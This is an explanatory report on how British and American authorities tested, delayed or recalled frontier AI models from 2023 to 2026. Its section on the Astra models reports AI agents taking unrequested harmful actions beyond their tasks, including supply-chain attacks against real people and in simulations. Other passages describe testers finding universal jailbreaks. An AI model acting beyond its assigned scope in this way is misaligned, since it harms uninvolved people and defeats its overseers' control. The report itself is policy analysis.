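# Have governments blocked or delayed frontier AI releases? The record from 2023 to 2026

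## What counts as blocking, delaying or conditioning a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability when it is released. The best-known in 2026 come from three American companies: OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In November 2023 the British government launched an AI Safety Institute at its summit at Bletchley Park. Since then government scientists have examined some frontier models before release, largely to find out whether they could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. It is a separate question whether any government has stopped, postponed or altered a release because of what a model could do.

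No testing institute (a government body that evaluates models but has no legal power over their release) is known to have refused a release. In June 2026, however, a US Commerce Department order led Anthropic to recall Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their launch, and a White House request led OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. No other refusal, recall or government-requested delay of a frontier model was known by early December 2026. By then, US policy had shifted towards self-policing by AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes a meeting on 3 December at which officials and six companies set dates for the companies to hire outside auditors and convene board committees, under a voluntary accord they had signed.

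### From trained model to general release

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a frontier model after training. This internal use carries its own risks, because employees may use the model to work on company code or on research towards its successor. Anthropic has announced that it will wait 14 days before using newly trained models for such research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

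A limited preview often follows, in which the developer releases the model to a small, named group of users. Google, for example, released Gemini 4 Argon only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts at the end of September 2026, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. General release, which some models never reach, is the point at which any member of the public or any paying customer can use the model.

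A developer releases a trained model together with safeguards, which are measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards to make it fit for public use, according to Gold's CNN report *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how several safeguards work together. The company trains the model to refuse prohibited requests, and separate programs called classifiers check the output as the model produces it. In higher-risk cases, a warning from a classifier can pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation. If the larger model judges the answer to be disallowed, the user never sees it. A warning can also prompt a review of the account, which may expose a pattern that no single conversation would.

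A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for a particular request or setting, while a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI reported using over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that treated one as grounds for recall would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic was a party to a dispute when it published this, and the argument serves its interests. The distinction is still useful, because a narrow jailbreak that exposes minor software flaws is much weaker grounds for stopping a model than a universal one that opens up its most dangerous abilities.

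Outside testers look for both the abilities and the jailbreaks. A pre-deployment test is an examination of a model by an outside body before general release, and it tends to fall in the last weeks before launch, when the developer is still adjusting the safeguards. How much testers can learn depends heavily on time. The British institute set out a pilot system of three tiers in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post that predates its change of name in February 2025:

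- Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those tests suggest a worrying jump in ability, staff add manual work, such as devising new attacks on the safeguards. This takes one to two weeks.
- The deepest tests can take several weeks. They bring in full teams of experts and sometimes include trials that measure how much the model helps a person with a task.

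Testers also want a "helpful only" version of the model, which only the developer can supply. This version lacks the trained refusals, which otherwise prevent testers from telling whether the model is unable to answer or is refusing to. The institute acknowledged that evaluators often work under time pressure when a launch is imminent, so it prepares its experiments in advance. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported for the Associated Press that a US executive order of June 2026 provided for up to 30 days of voluntary government vetting before public release. If the deepest tests need several weeks and the launch is ten days away, the testers have to do less unless the launch is delayed, which a testing institute has no power to require.

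### Which public bodies can intervene

Three kinds of public body appear in the record, and they differ mainly in what happens when a developer says no.

**Testing institutes** cannot compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024) said that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for the release decisions of the companies whose models it evaluates. It also said that it does not aim to designate any system as safe, so a completed test is not a licence. Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI. Developers give access voluntarily, so an institute can lose it. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House asked the two companies to hold models back from the British institute to make sure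 that US systems were secure before the models went to partners.

**Regulators with statutory power** can issue orders that bind a company whether or not it agrees. Data-protection authorities are the familiar example, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, is the regulator whose work is closest to frontier models. Statute limits what these regulators can demand and on what grounds. A data-protection authority can act against a chatbot over its handling of personal data, but it has no mandate to judge whether the chatbot could help to design a virus.

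**Executive departments** can sometimes use security powers that legislators wrote for other purposes. The American example is export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that export controls fit frontier models poorly. They regulate transfers across borders, but a frontier model stays on servers in the United States and customers everywhere use it through the cloud, so it is unclear what the "export" is. The power is broad and can be used quickly, but it includes no standard of model safety that a developer could meet in advance.

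The boundaries between these bodies are less firm in practice than in the definitions. CAISI has no power over releases, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order against Anthropic. Less than two weeks after that order, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and another White House office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. A request carries more weight when another part of the same government has just shown that it can compel a company to comply.

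### Refusal, recall, delay, condition and advice

The examples in this table concern an invented developer called Larch.

| Term | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A public body decides that a developer may not release a model. | A regulator finds that Larch's new model gives usable help with nerve agents and forbids its sale. |
| Recall | A public order leads to the withdrawal of a model already released. | A month after launch, a ministry orders Larch to take its model offline, and Larch does so. |
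| Delay | A public body orders or requests a postponement of general release. | Officials ask Larch to wait until they finish their tests. Larch moves its launch from May to July. |
| Condition | A public body requires or requests a change to a model, its safeguards or its users in return for release. | An agency agrees to the launch once Larch limits the hacking features to customers whose identity it has checked. |
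| Advice | A public body reports a finding or recommends a change and leaves the decision to the developer. | A testing institute shows Larch a prompt that defeats its filter. Larch fixes the filter and launches on the planned day. |

Real cases fit these terms less neatly. The June order against Anthropic barred only foreign nationals from using the two models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone to be sure of complying. The order still counts as a recall because it led to the withdrawal. The GPT-5.6 episode combined a delay with a condition, since OpenAI postponed general release and in the meantime served only customers the administration had approved.

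A government request is a condition if the release depends on the developer's answer, and otherwise it is advice. Outsiders often cannot tell which it is. In July 2026 CNBC, citing one unnamed person, reported that future limited previews would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. The story also ran as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The source's account would make government approval of partners a standing condition on every American preview, but the official's account implies that no such condition exists.

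### Five questions for each case

1. Who acted? The candidates are a testing institute, a regulator, an executive department and the developer itself.
2. Under what power? A statute and a security power both bind the developer. A request does not, at least formally.
3. On what ground? It may be a dangerous capability, weak safeguards, privacy, the content a model produces, or foreign policy. A ban over personal data is real state power over AI, but it is not evidence that a government would stop a model for being dangerous.
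4. What changed in the release, and for how long? The length of a delay runs from the date on which the developer had meant to launch, and companies often keep that date private.
5. How good is the evidence that the government caused the change?

Cause is the hardest of these to establish, partly because so many of the records are secret. The UK AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming its tests, and it publishes only some of its results. In 2024 it would not name the companies whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Its American counterpart has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that El Comercio ran in Spanish as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in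 August 2026 but did not release it, CBS News reported the following month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The people who know what happened have reasons to call a delay voluntary. The June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory federal licensing of AI models, so an official who admitted to approving a launch would be describing something close to what the order forbids. A company has to deal with the same officials over its next model. OpenAI disliked the review of GPT-5.6 and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, but said it went along because this was the "strongest path to broader availability". Conversely,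 a developer whose safeguards are not ready could find it convenient to let a government take the blame for a delay.

Officials have also described the government's role in different terms. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", Gold reported. About a week later, a source described the administration's decision on GPT-5.6 as a green light, and a White House official replied that "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. DW called the episode a delay by the White House.

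It is unclear what OpenAI would have done without the government's request. Its announcement attributes the limited preview to that request, but also cites the model's new capabilities, and uncertainty about how people might use them, as reasons for a phased release. OpenAI might therefore have staged the release to some extent anyway, though its open complaint about keeping the model from users suggests that it would have moved faster on its own. Google's preview of Argon looked much the same from outside, but Google described the restriction as its own choice and the US government's early access as voluntary.

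The evidence in these cases is strongest when both the company and the government acknowledge an order. In the recall, Anthropic announced the directive and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The evidence is somewhat weaker when a company confirms a request but officials describe it in softer terms, and weaker still when it comes from unnamed sources. Timing alone is very weak evidence. Even if a launch slips during government testing, the developer may have delayed it for its own reasons. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up.

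## Britain's AI Security Institute: tests without a veto

Britain founded the first state-backed body devoted to the safety of advanced AI. The institute cannot hold back a model, so any influence it has on releases can be seen only in changes developers made or launches they delayed.

### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, records a shared intention to test the next generation of models for national-security, safety and societal risks, both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for devising and running safety tests, and governments recognised an "increasing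 role" in ensuring that outside evaluations also happen. The UK government went further in its press release, describing the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe.

The agreement set no deadline for developers to hand over a model and no minimum period for testing, and the companies did not promise to wait for the results before launching. A developer could have given testers three days with a model and launched it on the fourth without breaking the agreement.

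The governments also described their role as testing models developed in their own countries, with the results going to other countries where the models would be deployed. This favoured the United States, because most leading developers are American and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. Britain's claim to test these companies' models rested on their goodwill and on a separate clause, which preserved each government's responsibility to protect its citizens from models deployed on its territory.

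Ministers were equally modest about the institute's authority. The phrase "not a regulator" dates from its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which also states that the institute "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The department hoped that evaluations would help governments and companies make better-informed decisions and give early warning of the worst risks.

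In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute called itself a "secondary check" and gave developers feedback with no warranty of accuracy. It lacked the capacity to test every model. It chose models by their estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used in training and how accessible the model was likely to be.

Ministers later changed the institute's name and its department, but not its powers. In a ministerial statement of February 2025, the government promised that the institute would take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That July, an MP asked whether the government planned to give it statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, regulators can oversee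 a hospital that diagnoses patients with a model or a bank that uses one to decide loans, but nobody gains authority over the model's launch. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, close to the prime minister, and still depends on voluntary access.

### Disputes over early access

Developers were slow to provide that access. In April 2024, Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported that most leading developers had not let the institute test their newest models before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.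 By May, the number of jurisdictions with safety institutes had grown to include the United States, Japan and Singapore, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024).

The AI Security Institute gave a more positive account in a progress report that same spring, writing that it had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing. Later in 2024 it reported that it had completed several such tests. Politico's account and the institute's may both be accurate, since access could have improved after Politico's report or could have covered only some models. The Bletchley statement does not settle the matter, because no company had committed to a particular model or date.

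A second dispute concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had made available in March 2025. That August, Time's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* reported on an open letter from British parliamentarians. The signatories complained that Google had released the model without publishing detailed information about its safety tests at the same time, which they considered a breach of commitments that companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent safety checks by the institute and other outside testers.

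The reply does not fully answer the complaint, which was about timing and disclosure. Testing a model after its public release can still find weaknesses, but too late to inform the decision to release it. No British body had the power to enforce the Seoul commitments, and Google kept the model on the market throughout.

### What developers changed after a test

By late 2024 the institute was publishing pre-deployment tests jointly with its American counterpart under a memorandum of understanding. The two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch in October, and published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) the following month. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to break its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks routinely got past the safeguards,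 which the institutes said was in line with earlier research on other AI systems.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* followed in December 2024. o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking exercises, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. OpenAI had already released o1 when the institutes published these results.

Neither report attributes any change in the model, its safeguards or its launch date to the tests, though the developers may have made changes privately. The Claude result suggests that little followed automatically from an adverse finding. Government testers defeated the safeguards with publicly available methods, and Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic could reasonably argue that the safeguards mattered less because it had judged the model to be below its own threshold for serious danger.

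That argument no longer applied to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. The product could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) reports that the British institute found universal jailbreaks in the safeguards against biological misuse, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response. A later OpenAI account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), describes a cycle in which the institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI repaired them and the institute attacked again, so the institute could check at least some of the repairs. OpenAI did not report that this work delayed the launch.

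In 2026, the institute's experts needed about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that obtained prohibited help with cyberattacks, according to the model's system card. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final version worked, because the version OpenAI had supplied for the check had a configuration problem. OpenAI released the model anyway, with no known delay.

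These two cases are the best evidence that the institute has improved a release. In both, it found a serious flaw that the developer had missed, and the developer tried to fix it before or around launch. The institute was still acting as an adviser, since nothing suggests that launch depended on OpenAI's response. A regulator with a veto could have blocked GPT-5.5 until someone confirmed the fix, whereas the institute could only report that it had been unable to confirm it.

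OpenAI is also the main source of information about the changes it made. A company benefits from describing a flaw that a government test found and the company quickly fixed, but it has less reason to describe findings it did not act on. The institute publishes only some of its results, so outsiders cannot compare the fixes with a complete list of weaknesses.

### The Astra models

In 2026 the institute faced a different problem when models did harmful things that nobody had asked for. In August it reported that AI agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had been given internet access for a cyber evaluation, had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. In a later post, the institute classed the model's behaviour as an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that victims will later install themselves.

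The institute responded by pausing its highest-risk cyber tests. It restricted internet access, began monitoring test runs in real time and reassessed how it designs the tests. It could not resume most of the work until the end of September, several weeks later, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behaved similarly in testing before its release, this time in a full simulation that put no real system at risk. The institute published the result on 28 September. The model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off, so the figures describe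 what the model tends to do without them, and customers using the protected product should see such behaviour less often.

OpenAI had started to roll out Astra on 3 September, more than three weeks earlier, so the published finding could no longer inform the first release. It could still lead OpenAI to tighten its monitoring or be more careful about which customers got the model with weaker cyber safeguards. It could also help companies decide how much access to give Astra on their own networks, and give testers something to look for in its successor.

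OpenAI may have known the result much earlier than the public did. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in early September that the institute had tested Astra "only last week", before public release. The institute also gives developers feedback directly. If OpenAI had the 29.2% figure by 3 September, it judged the risk acceptable with the classifiers on. If the institute finished its analysis later, OpenAI launched the model without that result. No public source establishes which happened, though the value of the test depends heavily on the answer.

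The next model followed a similar sequence. On 1 December the institute announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and the model solved the test the first time the institute ran it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for the attacker to find.

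The test was limited because the network had no human defenders and the models lacked the safeguards of the public versions. The institute still called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The institute was founded to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian that he had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer", Engadget reported.

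OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the announcement, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version, that the public model had stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber help, and that customers had to pass an extra security review for broader access. These measures would count as conditions if the institute or another public body had requested them in return for release, but OpenAI did not say that any had.

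The tests have had more visible effects outside the companies. After Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026, ministers wrote to business leaders that the institute had found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence than any it had previously assessed. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* also included the institute's estimate that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from every eight. The prime minister received the Zero Energy findings before the institute published them in December, TRT Haber reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

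This is close to the role set out in the founding document. A government that cannot stop a model can still prepare people for it, and a few weeks' notice can help a company that has old software to replace. But the institute can only give that notice if it sees the model early.

### Washington asks to test first

The institute's early access came into doubt in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, without giving it to the institute beforehand. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. On 16 June, a minister had told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). British officials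 told the Financial Times that they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He also stressed that the institute had tested Astra before release, and that its relationships allowed it to test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

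On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from ONCD, the White House cyber office that had been involved in the GPT-5.6 delay. Stan (2026), citing Politico in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a senior administration official's explanation that the developers were American companies and that the White House had applied the same policy to "every new frontier model".

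The evidence for the request is fairly good. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, so unnamed officials in both the US and Britain had acknowledged the request. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.

It is less certain that the request explains the absence of Mythos 5.1. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. When Anthropic launched the model, it limited access to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. This fits a government request, but Anthropic did not say it had received one. The official also referred to "every new frontier model", yet the British institute had tested Astra only three weeks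 earlier. Both can be true if American testers had already finished with Astra, or if the policy was looser than the official implied.

The request did not delay a general release or set conditions on what OpenAI or Anthropic could sell, but it put Britain second in the queue, which could weaken British testing a good deal. If American officials take most of the 30 days allowed for voluntary review and the developer launches soon afterwards, the British institute will probably have to finish its deeper tests after launch or skip them. The American position had some support in the Bletchley text, where governments described testing as a task for the country where a model is developed.

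The British government avoided a public quarrel, saying in a statement that the institute still worked closely with the US government and both companies. It said of AI's risks that "no country can tackle them alone". Officials played down the effect of the request. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety, while Donald Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported.

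The restriction seems to have been short-lived. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, so the reversal rested on one newspaper's report. The institute's tests are better evidence that access resumed. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in October that it was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. OpenAI also said the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its November release, which suggests that access was restored at least to OpenAI's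 models.

Narayan said he was confident Britain could test the latest models as a result of its conversations with Washington. He also said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

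## The American testing institute: agreements, reports and loss of control

The United States founded its AI Safety Institute after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The order let the Commerce Department, which housed the institute, require developers to report their safety test results. The British institute never had such backing. President Donald Trump ended the reporting duty in January 2025. The institute kept testing models by agreement with their developers, but in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments.

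### The reporting duty in the 2023 order

The order directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report any they had run on helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

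The duty initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) reported that no model had yet been trained with 10²⁶ operations. The research organisation Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of that number.

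This provision did not let the government decide whether a model could be released. Companies had to report "on an ongoing basis", but they did not have to wait for a reply before launching. The provision set no standard that a model had to meet and stated no consequence for a bad result.

Members of the administration sometimes spoke as if there were. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the reports would allow the government "to judge whether that's enough". When the duty took effect in January 2024, White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that "companies need to meet that bar", according to Carrier Management (2024).

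Experts disagreed about what would happen to a company that fell short. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the model or even order its deletion. He pointed out that the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the reporting duty, could be used to make companies stop producing things as well as start. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought using the act against the developer of an unsafe model "would be a stretch" and might lead to a lawsuit. He considered even mandatory disclosure "very aggressive".

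*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a president can bind private companies by executive order only with a power that comes from the Constitution or Congress. The act's powers are tied to national defence, and the firm left open whether they covered disclosures about AI models. No attempt to block a model under the act is known, so Hammond's reading went untested.

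About a year after the order, the Department of Commerce said that companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It had also proposed a rule that would require such reports every quarter. Quarterly reports would have helped officials follow the industry's progress, but a report could easily have arrived weeks after the launch of the model it described.

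Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The reporting duty and the proposed rule stopped that day, according to the privacy association IAPP.

### The 2024 agreements and the change of name

The institute's access to models came from separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced on 29 August 2024. The institute would receive major new models from each company "prior to and following their public release", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It planned to work with the companies on ways to evaluate and reduce risks and, with the British institute, to give them feedback on possible safety improvements.

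The announcement mentions no power to approve a release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they also did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. Under the agreements, the institute could therefore find a serious flaw and tell only the developer.

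The memoranda were legally weaker than the order, but the relationships they created outlasted it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute under Trump, although they no longer had to report their test results to the government.

In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its job was to develop ways of testing advanced AI and to support technical standards. The new name dropped the word "safety", which fits what the Congressional Research Service describes as an apparent shift in federal policy. The Biden order was concerned with AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, while later policy put more weight on security threats such as cyberattacks.

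### What the institute published

The best-known reports on American models cover the two joint tests with the British institute, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Both reports came out after the models launched. The American institute is not known to have published a report assessing an American model before its release, or to have criticised a developer's decision to release one in a report.

The institute was harsher in public about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with "Shortcomings and Risks" in the title. An evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro followed on 1 May 2026. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, cited both in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He wrote that the institute had found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and had shown publicly how leading Chinese models compared with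 American ones. He thought the findings helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

Part of the difference may be that DeepSeek's models really were less secure. The institute also risked less by criticizing DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so the institute could test them without an agreement, and DeepSeek could not retaliate by cutting off access. If the institute publicly attacked an OpenAI or Anthropic launch, it would risk losing early access to that company's next model. The US government also wanted American companies to stay ahead.

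The DeepSeek reports also could not block or delay a release, since the models were already public. Any influence they had was on customers. A bank that reads about a security flaw, for example, can choose another model.

### A dismissal and a deleted announcement

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. Within days, the White House abruptly asked him to resign, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.

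The Commerce Department was more guarded. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in another direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked a replacement, Chris Fall, whereas the Journal described Burns as already leading the institute. The accounts agree that he had the job, or was about to start it, and lost it within days. The reason is less certain, though the Post and the Journal both link it to Anthropic.

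If they are right, a candidate's chances depend on how the White House happens to feel about a former employer, since Burns had also worked at OpenAI and nobody reported that as an obstacle. That is awkward for a testing body, because many of the people who know how to examine a frontier model learned to do so at the companies that build them.

In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. The 2024 memoranda covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the new arrangements would have added three companies they left out.

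It is unclear whether the work stopped. Google was giving the US government early access to Gemini 4 Argon by the end of September, so some testing with that company evidently went ahead, under the May plan or another. Still, the deletion showed that CAISI could not announce its own partnerships without White House consent.

### The halt to public reports

Trump signed the executive order on 2 June. About a week later, the Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had argued for giving security more weight in model evaluations.

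The order moved the centre of the work to security agencies by giving them classified tests of models' cyber abilities. Budd's letter notes that the order let the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A national-security memorandum issued the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. The Journal reported that some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing.

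The White House did not directly address the halt when the Journal asked about it. Spokeswoman Liz Huston said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together. She also praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

The Journal's sources described a pause while the order took effect. That explanation is reasonable for a short period, because officials deciding which findings to classify would not want another agency to publish similar ones in the meantime. It becomes less convincing with time. The order set a deadline of 1 August for the testing framework, and the White House completed it that month, but the reports did not resume.

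OpenAI was among the companies that sided with CAISI. It talked to administration officials about the importance of preserving the institute's power, and in early June it published a policy blueprint that called for giving the institute more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies.

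OpenAI had its own reasons to prefer CAISI, a familiar partner with no power to stop a launch. Analysts told the Journal that developers might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. OpenAI's support is good evidence that CAISI's tests were useful to developers, but much weaker evidence that CAISI could have restrained a developer.

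David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, and other advisers warned more broadly that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. Moving tests from CAISI to the security agencies would not resolve that concern and could make it worse, because those agencies have more ways to delay a release that worries them. By then Sacks had left his White House post for the president's council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was still making a similar argument within the White House.

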